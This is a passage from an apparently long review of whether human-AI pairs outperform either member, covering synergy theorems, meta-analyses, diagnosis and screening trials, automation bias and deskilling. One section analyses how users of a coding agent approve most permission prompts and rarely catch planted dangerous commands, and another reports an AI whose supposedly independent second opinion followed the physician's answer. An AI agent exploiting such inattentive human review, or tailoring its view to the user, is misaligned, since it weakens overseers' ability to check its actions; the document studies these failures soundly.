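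The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into a yes or a no. A rule that is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate member, whatever the cases are like, must always follow the same member, except that it may follow the other when that member is completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest a practical version of this exception, in which one member decides and the other overrides only obvious errors. Even 95 per cent confidence is not enough for a guarantee, because an estimate that is calibrated across all cases may not be calibrated across those where the other member disagrees.

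This result shows that every rule that really combines the two members' judgements fails in at least one situation, not that such failures are common. It also applies only when performance is measured by the number of right answers. If the measure is the squared error of the probabilities, averaging never does worse than the less accurate member.

The theorem also assumes that nobody has records of how the two members' judgements, taken together, relate to the outcome. Anyone with such records for the 18 patients would see that the combination of 75 and 33 per cent always meant a healthy patient, and could get all 18 right. Peng and colleagues identify learning of this kind as one way to make combination work. Another is independence, which explains why a majority vote of many independent jurors can beat any single juror, but no one can ensure that a person and an AI err independently. A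 clinic that wants synergy therefore has good reason to record the judgement each member made before seeing the other's, as well as their final decision.

### A proposed limit on shared errors

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) consider all rules that turn two answers and two confidence ratings into one answer. They claim to have found an exact threshold for the correlation between the members' errors, below which some rule achieves synergy and at or above which none does. This correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 0.63 in the example with 12 shared errors. They also derive bounds on the gain, based on how well each member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

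In a test on 4,000 human-AI pairs drawn from the distorted-picture data, pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member. The others gained 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Gains were also larger when one member's confidence was much more informative than the other's.

The broad pattern is plausible, but the formulas have problems. For two members with the same accuracy a, the formula for the correlation threshold gives a²/(1 − a). The threshold is 0.5 at 50 per cent accuracy but 3.2 at 80 per cent, and a correlation can't exceed 1. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only near chance, yet they illustrate the theorem with members who are 80 per cent accurate. Another of their formulas can guarantee a gain of about 20 percentage points when the better member is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases.

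The impossibility claim also conflicts with the model of Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally able members always gain from an ideal combination unless their noise is perfectly correlated. The paper that makes the claim only sketches its proofs and refers readers to an extended version. Until somebody resolves these conflicts, it is safer to conclude only that shared errors make synergy harder.

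### Answers that neither member started with

These theorems are about combining existing answers. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude dialogue in which the members come up with new answers, so their limit would not apply to such dialogue even if the formulas were right. The rules that Peng and colleagues study use only each member's probability, so they don't allow one member to ask the other a question.

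Neither Njeri nor the software had diagnosed a heart defect, so no rule for choosing between their answers could have produced that diagnosis. It came from the further examination that the alert prompted.

Reconsidering a case can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one of Campagner and colleagues' data sets, orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays. In 14 judgements, the doctor and the AI were both wrong at first, and the doctor's final answer was right in ten of them. But in the 177 judgements where both were right at first, the doctor changed to a wrong answer 16 times. The doctors still achieved synergy, because they gained much more by resolving disagreements with the AI.

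Ferrario proposes a stricter definition of synergy, in which the pair must beat whichever member does better on each case. In the example with independent errors, that raises the target from 85 to 97, and a pair that resolved every disagreement correctly would only tie. Blending two estimates can sometimes achieve synergy in this sense, though choosing between two answers never can. If a tumour measures 20 millimetres and the members estimate 16 and 24, their average is more accurate than either estimate. The stricter definition helps show whether a pair produces anything new, but it is a poor guide to whether a hospital should use the pair, because no hospital has the option of always using whichever member will do better on each case.

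### What synergy leaves out

Synergy is a yes-or-no test, so a pair that avoids one extra error in 10,000 cases passes it just as a pair that avoids 1,000 does. The test also ignores how much work the improvement took. Ferrario and colleagues propose measuring the gain, G = min(E_H, E_A) − E_P, and subtracting the cost:

net gain = G − λc

Here c is the amount of resources used in working together, such as minutes of staff time, and λ is the smallest reduction in errors that the institution would accept per unit of c. If the person who raised the score from 85 to 89 spent three minutes on each of the 100 cases, the pair used 300 minutes to avoid four errors, or 75 minutes per error. That may be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in sorting holiday photographs. The formula does not determine λ, so an institution must state a value to use it.

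Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and her voice-recognition tool are both accurate and usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. Each extra round of checking takes her time, needs documentation that will stand up in court and delays other cases. A synergy score would not measure this extra work and delay, or the practices that mainly make the laboratory reliable: using the tool only under tested conditions, having colleagues review the work and testing examiners' skills.

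A pair can also be reliable without synergy. If an AI never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, but a person who always followed it would always be right. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require synergy. That seems right, because a company could meet the requirement with a tiny gain and neglect everything else.

Whether to measure augmentation or synergy also depends on what would happen without the pair. In Njeri's clinic, somebody has to hold the stethoscope, so the realistic alternative is a clinician without the software, and augmentation is the relevant test. A screening programme that could let software clear mammograms alone needs to know whether adding a radiologist improves on the software by enough to justify her time.

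## What experiments with human-AI pairs have found

On average, the human-AI pairs that researchers have tested achieve augmentation but not synergy. This result comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the findings of earlier studies. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several versions of the AI or measured performance in several ways, so there were 370 comparisons.

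### Gains over people, losses against the better member

One experiment might count correct diagnoses while another rates the quality of a piece of writing. To put such results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = J × (M_P − M_B) / S

M_P is the pairs' mean score, and M_B is the mean score of the baseline, such as the AI alone. S is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose pairs average 72 per cent on a test, the AI alone scores 75 per cent, and S is 10 points. Then g is about −0.3, which means the pairs score about three tenths of a standard deviation below the AI alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If people's scores varied half as much, the same three-point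 gap would give a g of about −0.6, so g doesn't measure the number of extra errors.

| Baseline | Pair's average g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| The better member | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The AI alone | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| The weaker member | 1.14 (0.90 to 1.38) |

The average pair therefore scores between its two members, closer to the better one. But results vary widely, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7 per cent of the variation in the synergy results to real differences between experiments and the rest to chance in who took part. The pair beat both members in 140 (44 per cent) of the 315 comparisons that scored people's decisions on accuracy. Some of those wins were probably luck, but pairs do sometimes beat their better member.

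The estimated gain over people alone may be too high. Small experiments tended to report larger gains than big ones, a sign that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign in the synergy results.

Average scores also hide rare but serious errors, which matter in hospitals and courts. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee raised this objection to an early version of the paper, arguing that such errors are why people stay involved in high-stakes decisions. The final paper accepts that this may be a reason to include people even when the AI is more accurate overall. That reason holds only if people catch the rare errors, and few of the experiments were designed to test whether they do.

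### Relative skill and type of task

The clearest pattern is that the pair's results depend on which member is better alone. The pair beat both members by an average of 0.46 in the 121 comparisons where the person was better, but fell short of the AI by an average of 0.54 in the 249 where the AI was better. In the clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues studied, synergy also appeared only where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI.

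Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People alone were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73 per cent for the AI and 69 per cent for the pair. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

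That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. If errors on the hotel reviews were independent, only the AI would be right in about 33 of every 100 cases and only the person in about 15. To beat the AI, the pair would have to resolve more than 69 per cent of these disagreements correctly, which is hard for people who do little better than chance on the reviews themselves. A person who is better than the AI, however, can match the better member's score just by keeping her own answers.

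The results also depended on the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, pairs fell short of the better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they beat the better member by 0.19. The difference between task types is statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. A lawyer drafting a letter, for instance, might decide what to argue and let the software fill in the standard paragraphs. In most of the decision tasks, both members produced a complete answer, so one answer was redundant.

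However, the effect of the type of task is hard to separate from the relative skill of people and AI. In the creation tasks, the pair beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52, which implies that people were generally better than the AI. In the decision tasks, the pair beat the AI by 0.22 and the person by 0.65, which implies that the AI was generally better. The advantage of creation tasks may therefore have come largely from the weakness of the AI of the time, and could disappear as AI gets better at writing and drawing.

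Nearly all these systems were older than today's chatbots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes most of them as classifiers, programs that assign a case to a category, and cautions against applying the results to current models. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, only three months before the search period ended. In 65 of the comparisons, researchers simulated the AI's answers instead of using a working system. The average result against the better member of the pair rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which suggests improvement. One might have expected language models, which can discuss a case as well as classify it, to continue the trend.

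### The same gap with generative AI

So far, pairs of people and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, have not outperformed the better of the two working alone, on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, conducted a meta-analysis of 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20. The two meta-analyses had different rules for including studies, so the larger loss doesn't prove that pairs have got worse. But it doesn't support the hope that conversational AI would produce synergy by itself.

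There is much less evidence on synergy than the number of papers suggests, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. Without that comparison, researchers can show that a chatbot helps people but not that people improve on what the chatbot does alone.

AI agents also did most of the work of the new meta-analysis, including searching for papers, selecting them and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an agent based on another company's model repeat a sample of the decisions, and its results matched 90 per cent of the initial screening decisions and 83 per cent of the final choices. They acknowledge that their own checks covered few papers, and that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

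*AutoAnalysis* requires peer review, which also adds a delay, so most of its experiments probably tested models well behind those of late 2026. Recent work outside it has the same problem. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compares human and AI predictions of how new ventures would fare, and its best forecaster was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. No pairing of a person with a model, including Gemini with the best human expert, predicted better than Gemini alone. The study combined the predictions after they were made, so the result does not rule out a gain when people and models discuss a venture before predicting. Experiments that compare a 2026 model with people and with human-AI pairs would be more informative, but they are scarce.

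### Whether people had a chance to learn

In a typical experiment, a participant sees 30 cases with the AI's advice and never finds out which answers were right, so she can't learn when the AI's judgment is reliable or when her own is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think that this lack of feedback makes human-AI pairs look worse than they could be. They reanalyzed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions that told participants the correct answer after each case, a practice known as outcome feedback.

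Comparisons with outcome feedback had an average g of 0.12 against the better member, while those without it had −0.17. Allowing for uncertainty, the plausible difference between them ran from just below zero to 0.69. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its advice:

| AI explains its advice | Comparisons | Average g against the better member (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
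| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

This makes sense because an explanation shows a participant which features of a case the AI relied on, but she needs to see the outcome to learn whether relying on them was a good idea. If the AI labels reviews fake because they mention no room details, and several of those labels turn out to be wrong, she can start to discount that reason. Without outcomes, a fluent explanation may only make bad advice more convincing. This could also explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no difference on average.

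The evidence is weak. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. The most striking result depends on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. In three experiments for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time only when they had useful signs of its reliability.

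Even if feedback helps, the experiments without it may be realistic. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years that she missed a cancer, and may never learn it if the patient moves away. Employers who want the benefit of feedback would have to collect outcomes and show them to staff.

### An inventory game in which the pair won

A recent exception to the average comes from a task with plenty of feedback. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people in a classroom play an online game in which they managed a shop's stock of one product at a time. In each period the player decided how much to order, without knowing how much customers would buy. Her profit for the period was

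p × s − h × l

where s is the number of units sold, l the number left over, p the margin on each sale and h the cost of holding a unit until the next period. If she ordered too little she lost sales, and if she ordered too much she paid for storage. Deliveries could arrive late, and some never arrived.

A conventional algorithm calculated a recommended order from past demand. A language model could adjust this recommendation using information about the product and the season. Each player managed three products, with a different arrangement for each. Baek and colleagues also ran the software without a player and compared profits on a standard scale.

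| Who decides each order | Average score |
|---|---|
| The algorithm | 0.376 |
| A person, after seeing the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| The language model, using the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| A person, after seeing the language model's advice | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

For each product, Baek and colleagues compared people who had the language model's advice with whichever did better, the language model alone or people who had only the algorithm. The people with the language model's advice did about 10 per cent better, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

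Players improved on the language model's advice partly by noticing lost deliveries. The algorithm still counted these as on their way, and the language model did not always correct for this, so players ordered more than it advised. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer. The language model made the same kinds of correction to the algorithm. The player and the language model could therefore complement each other with the same kinds of skill, as long as they made different mistakes.

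An average gain does not show that any player working with the AI did better than both that player alone and the AI alone. If weak players copied the AI and matched its score, while strong players ignored it and scored what they would have scored anyway, the class average could beat both the AI and the average unaided player, although nobody achieved synergy. Testing for synergy would require the same player's scores with and without the language model on the same product, but each player managed each product only once.

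Baek and colleagues get around this with a lower bound. Let a be the score of the better member, either the player without the language model or the language model without the player, and let b be the score of the pair. For any score t, let F_a(t) be the share of players for whom a is at most t, and F_b(t) the share for whom b is at most t. Then

share of players who gain ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t).

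Suppose the better member of the pair, whether player or AI, would score 0.5 or less alone for 70 per cent of players, but only 40 per cent of pairs score that low. Then at least 30 per cent of players must be in pairs that outscored their better member. The estimates for the three products were 60, 30 and 36 per cent.

These bounds are less certain than they look. Each combination of product and arrangement had only about 21 players, and two groups of that size could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. The largest gap also can't be negative, so it means little that the published intervals exclude zero. The average gain per player was clearly positive for only one of the three products. For the blazers it was slightly negative, though that could be due to chance.

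The game therefore gives good evidence of synergy for the class as a whole and weaker evidence for individuals. It did not test unaided people, since even players without the language model had the algorithm's advice. This probably made the benchmark harder to beat, but it also resembles a real stockroom, where managers already have such software. Still, a classroom game with three products is limited evidence for advising retailers.

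### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known case of a pair doing much worse than its better member comes from medical diagnosis. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal reference tools, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had used AI.

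The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated gain was two points, with a plausible range from a loss of four to a gain of eight, so the pair showed no clear augmentation. It also fell far short of synergy, because GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, since the researchers had refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists other explanations, such as physicians holding on to their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of these. The score for GPT-4 alone also came from only three runs through the six cases, and clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts for it, which is much of the work of diagnosis. The marking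 rewarded written reasons for and against each diagnosis, which may favour a model that writes at length over a physician in a hurry.

GPT-4 was more helpful for deciding how to manage patients' care, where there is often no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about such decisions, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources.

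A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), changed how the physician and the AI worked together. It used the same six cases and a similar marking scheme with 70 physicians. This time the physicians pasted the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4, so the answer did not depend on their skill at asking questions. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then the AI gave its view, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and commented on both.

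Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who answered before seeing it finished with 82 per cent. The second group's initial answers, which served as the comparison without AI, scored 75 per cent, so both arrangements achieved augmentation. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the abstract and 87 per cent according to the results section. Neither arrangement differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial does not show synergy or establish that the pair was as good as the AI.

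The gain was much larger than in the earlier trial, but the two trials took place a year apart, with different physicians and different versions of the software, so better collaboration is one of several possible explanations. Among physicians who answered first, revising after the AI's comments raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

The AI was instructed to form its second opinion by analysing the case independently before considering the physician's answer, but Everett and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that its analysis followed her answer anyway. A second opinion like this is less useful than it appears, because it can repeat the physician's mistake and make her more confident in it. A simple remedy would be to run the analysis before giving the AI her answer.

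### Trials that leave out the AI alone

The largest trials usually test whether AI improves an existing service, so they compare people working with AI to people working without it. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomised about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software rated the risk in each set of images and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

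Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. More detections are not always better, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds and which include tumours that screening missed. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This showed that screening with AI was no worse by this measure, but not that it was better.

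MASAI is stronger evidence than the German screening study, in which radiologists chose when to use the software. But MASAI had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't show synergy. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the software's marks from the benefit of sending the riskiest images to two radiologists.

Trials of programmers have found a similar gap. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial of 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

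In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up. Returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, but both results were also consistent with AI making no difference. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the true gain was larger. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to programming in 2026, but it is unclear how much has changed.

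Neither study timed an AI agent doing the tasks alone, and a human-AI pair that is faster than a programmer may still be slower than an agent. The developers' mistaken impressions are perhaps the more lasting result. Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations also tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and she recommended randomised comparisons of people, AI and the combination. Such tests are necessary because, as the developers' errors show, even skilled people who use a tool every day can misjudge whether it helps them.

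### Who does what, and in what order

The table below sorts the experiments that measured both the person and the AI. The first two rows and the last three come from the 2024 meta-analysis. The last three are the only experiments it found in which researchers divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

| Task | Better alone | Order of work | Pair against the better member |
|---|---|---|---|
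| Spotting fake reviews | AI | AI advises, person decides | 4 points worse |
| Identifying birds | Person | AI advises, person decides | 9 points better |
| Ordering stock | AI, narrowly on average | AI advises, person decides | About 10% better |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | AI | Physician consults AI as she wishes | 16 points worse |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | AI | AI answers first | 2 to 5 points worse, not significant |
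| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | AI | Physician answers first | 5 to 8 points worse, not significant |
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | AI | Therapist corrects AI's analysis, AI decides | 6 points better |
| Classifying images | AI | AI assigns each image to itself or a person | 9 points better |
| Summarising posts | Person | AI drafts, person edits | 0.3 points worse out of 7 |

Relative skill predicts many of these results but not all. The therapists were right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent, but together they were right 93 per cent of the time. The therapists told the software which features of the patient's case it had got wrong, and it then produced a new assessment, so they were not choosing between two finished answers. With the summaries, people working alone did better than the AI, but they produced worse summaries when they edited its weaker drafts than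 when they wrote from scratch.

It is less clear whether the order of work matters. When the AI went first in the diagnosis trial, physicians scored three points higher overall, which could be due to chance, but nearly nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The contrast was stronger in the inventory game. The same language model helped players who decided every order themselves, but players did significantly worse when it placed the orders and they could only offer guidance at intervals. Players in the loop thus added more than players on the loop. Baek and colleagues warn that a better model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse this difference.

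Dividing the work looks promising, but the evidence for it is slight. *AutoAnalysis* also finds that pairs did better, relative to their better member, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments differed in many other ways, so they treat this as a hypothesis to test. Dividing the work also requires sending each case to the right member. The image classifier did this by learning both to classify each image and to predict how people would classify it. It kept the images on which it was predicted to be more reliable, and the pair reached 84 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for people and 75 per cent for the AI. A hospital that wanted to divide scans this way would first need records of how its own radiologists had read similar ones.

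## When the person in the loop has no real control

In most experiments on human-AI pairs, the person had the formal right to make the final decision, but that right may give little real control. An operator has effective control only when she has the information, time, skill and power to change the outcome, and uses them when it matters.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators had the power to change the outcome but lacked the information to use it well. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) recounts how a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse.

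A person can have too little time to take control even when nothing is moving fast. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who ran industrial plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system hasn't had that preparation, so she acts on very little information. The shopkeeper with the German contract lacked the skill to read it, and more time would not have helped.

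To have real control, a person needs both the technical means to intervene and the freedom to use them. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, operators on the night shift turned off the automatic control whenever no managers were around. They were able to turn it off but didn't have their employer's permission. An overseer who can reject an AI's advice, but falls behind her targets each time she does, is in a similar position.

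### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible.

1. The designer automates the tasks he can specify and leaves the operator the rest. That remainder is an arbitrary collection, and it includes the abnormal situations.
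2. The operator therefore takes over when something has already gone wrong. At that moment she needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload than usual.
3. Her skill has faded in the meantime. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long spell of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice.
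4. Her knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned in manual work, but their successors may never learn them.
5. Watching is itself hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
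6. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, and now expects her to judge whether it is making them well. In Bainbridge's words, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge drew on earlier research and on experience in industry, and did not test the whole argument in an experiment. The sixth step is too strong as a general rule, because she had in mind decisions that a computer makes faster, and on more dimensions, than anyone can follow. Vyonne Njeri could check AI Consult's advice with a stethoscope, whether or not her judgement was better than the software's. The third and fourth steps depend on how often the operator still does the work. A radiologist who receives only the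 scans that software could not clear still practises on difficult cases every day. A programmer whose agent writes all the code until something breaks is much closer to Bainbridge's operator.

### Automation bias and the 93 per cent

An operator may have everything she needs to control a system and still not exercise that control. Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, she fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. In a commission error, she follows the system's advice even though the evidence in front of her contradicts it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study of London police using live facial recognition. The officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

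By default, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The approval rate is often quoted as evidence of inattention, but it does not show how closely users looked, which Anthropic did not measure there.

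Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the user rejects, and f the share of harmless requests that she rejects. Her approval rate is then

A = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 70 and approves 93 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 70 requests at random also approves 93 per cent but stops only about five of the harmful ones. If ten of the 1,000 were harmful, the perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. Only c shows whether a reviewer is preventing harm, and measuring c requires cases known to be harmful.

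Anthropic later created such cases in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent in a specially built environment. They knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

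This is direct evidence of commission errors, with some weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's data is at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that repetition dulls attention, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Even so, the true catch rate could be much higher than the measured 13.6 per cent and the prompts would still be an unreliable safeguard. By August 2026 real users were approving 97 per cent of prompts, and this experiment makes inattention a more plausible explanation than it would be from the approval rate alone.

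### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is now a well-known test case for Bainbridge's worry about fading skill. The doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, colonoscopies were done with or without AI, depending on the date. The study compared only those done without AI, in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

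| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 per cent lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

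The study was observational, and its most serious difficulty is that the work itself changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers did not record, detection would have fallen without any change in the doctors. The third row of the table fits that explanation, because even with the software, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had also lost concentration during the assisted examinations.

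Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back out. Busier doctors may have looked more quickly. She also notes that detection was low by American standards from the start, so the result may not apply to the United States. Detection fell mostly for ordinary adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

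"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for what happened. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the possibility that the doctors had simply changed over time, arguing that the skills of such experienced people would hardly shift in a few months. That is reasonable, but it counts equally against the idea that the AI eroded those skills. A lapse of attention, of the kind the researchers describe, could set in much faster and might be easier to reverse.

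By contrast, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without software did not decline, and that the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. The study followed one centre for three years after it had installed the software in half of its examination rooms, and matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 examined without it. This study was also observational. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the team accepted that unmeasured differences between the groups probably explained why more invasive cancers were found among patients examined without the software. They also thought the studies of deskilling varied too much for definitive conclusions. On present evidence, a loss of performance is a credible risk, but nobody has established how large it is or how often it occurs.

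### Does requiring a human make a system safe?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its decisions. Green found 41 policies and guidance documents that do so. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress the human's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The reasoning behind them can be set out like this:

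1. The system makes some harmful mistakes.
2. An operator who reviews its outputs will recognise most of those mistakes.
3. She will override them, without also overriding too many correct outputs.
4. Her override will change the outcome.
5. So a system that is too unreliable to run alone is safe enough to run with an operator.

Everyone accepts the first premise, but Green mainly disputes the second. He argues that people are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is, so they reject good advice and follow bad advice. Explaining the algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but it often fails to help and can increase trust in wrong outputs.

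Green disputes the third premise with evidence on American judges who receive a score for how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. The judges frequently override recommendations to release people, so they are not rubber-stamping the algorithm, but these overrides increase detention. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The fourth premise is usually true in such settings, since judges and officials already have the authority to override the algorithm, but that authority does not improve the outcome.

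The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true, because operators could catch most mistakes and still miss too many. In the Kenyan record review, 58 per cent of AI Consult's harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. If a system made ten harmful recommendations in 100 cases and its operators let the same share through, about six would remain. Whether six is acceptable depends on the harm they would cause, not on whether a human is present.

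Some regulators have tried to judge whether human involvement is meaningful by how often people disagree with the machine. Green reports guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. This repeats the error about the 93 per cent. A reviewer of an excellent system should nearly always agree with it, and an official worried about her agreement rate could satisfy the rule by overriding good decisions.

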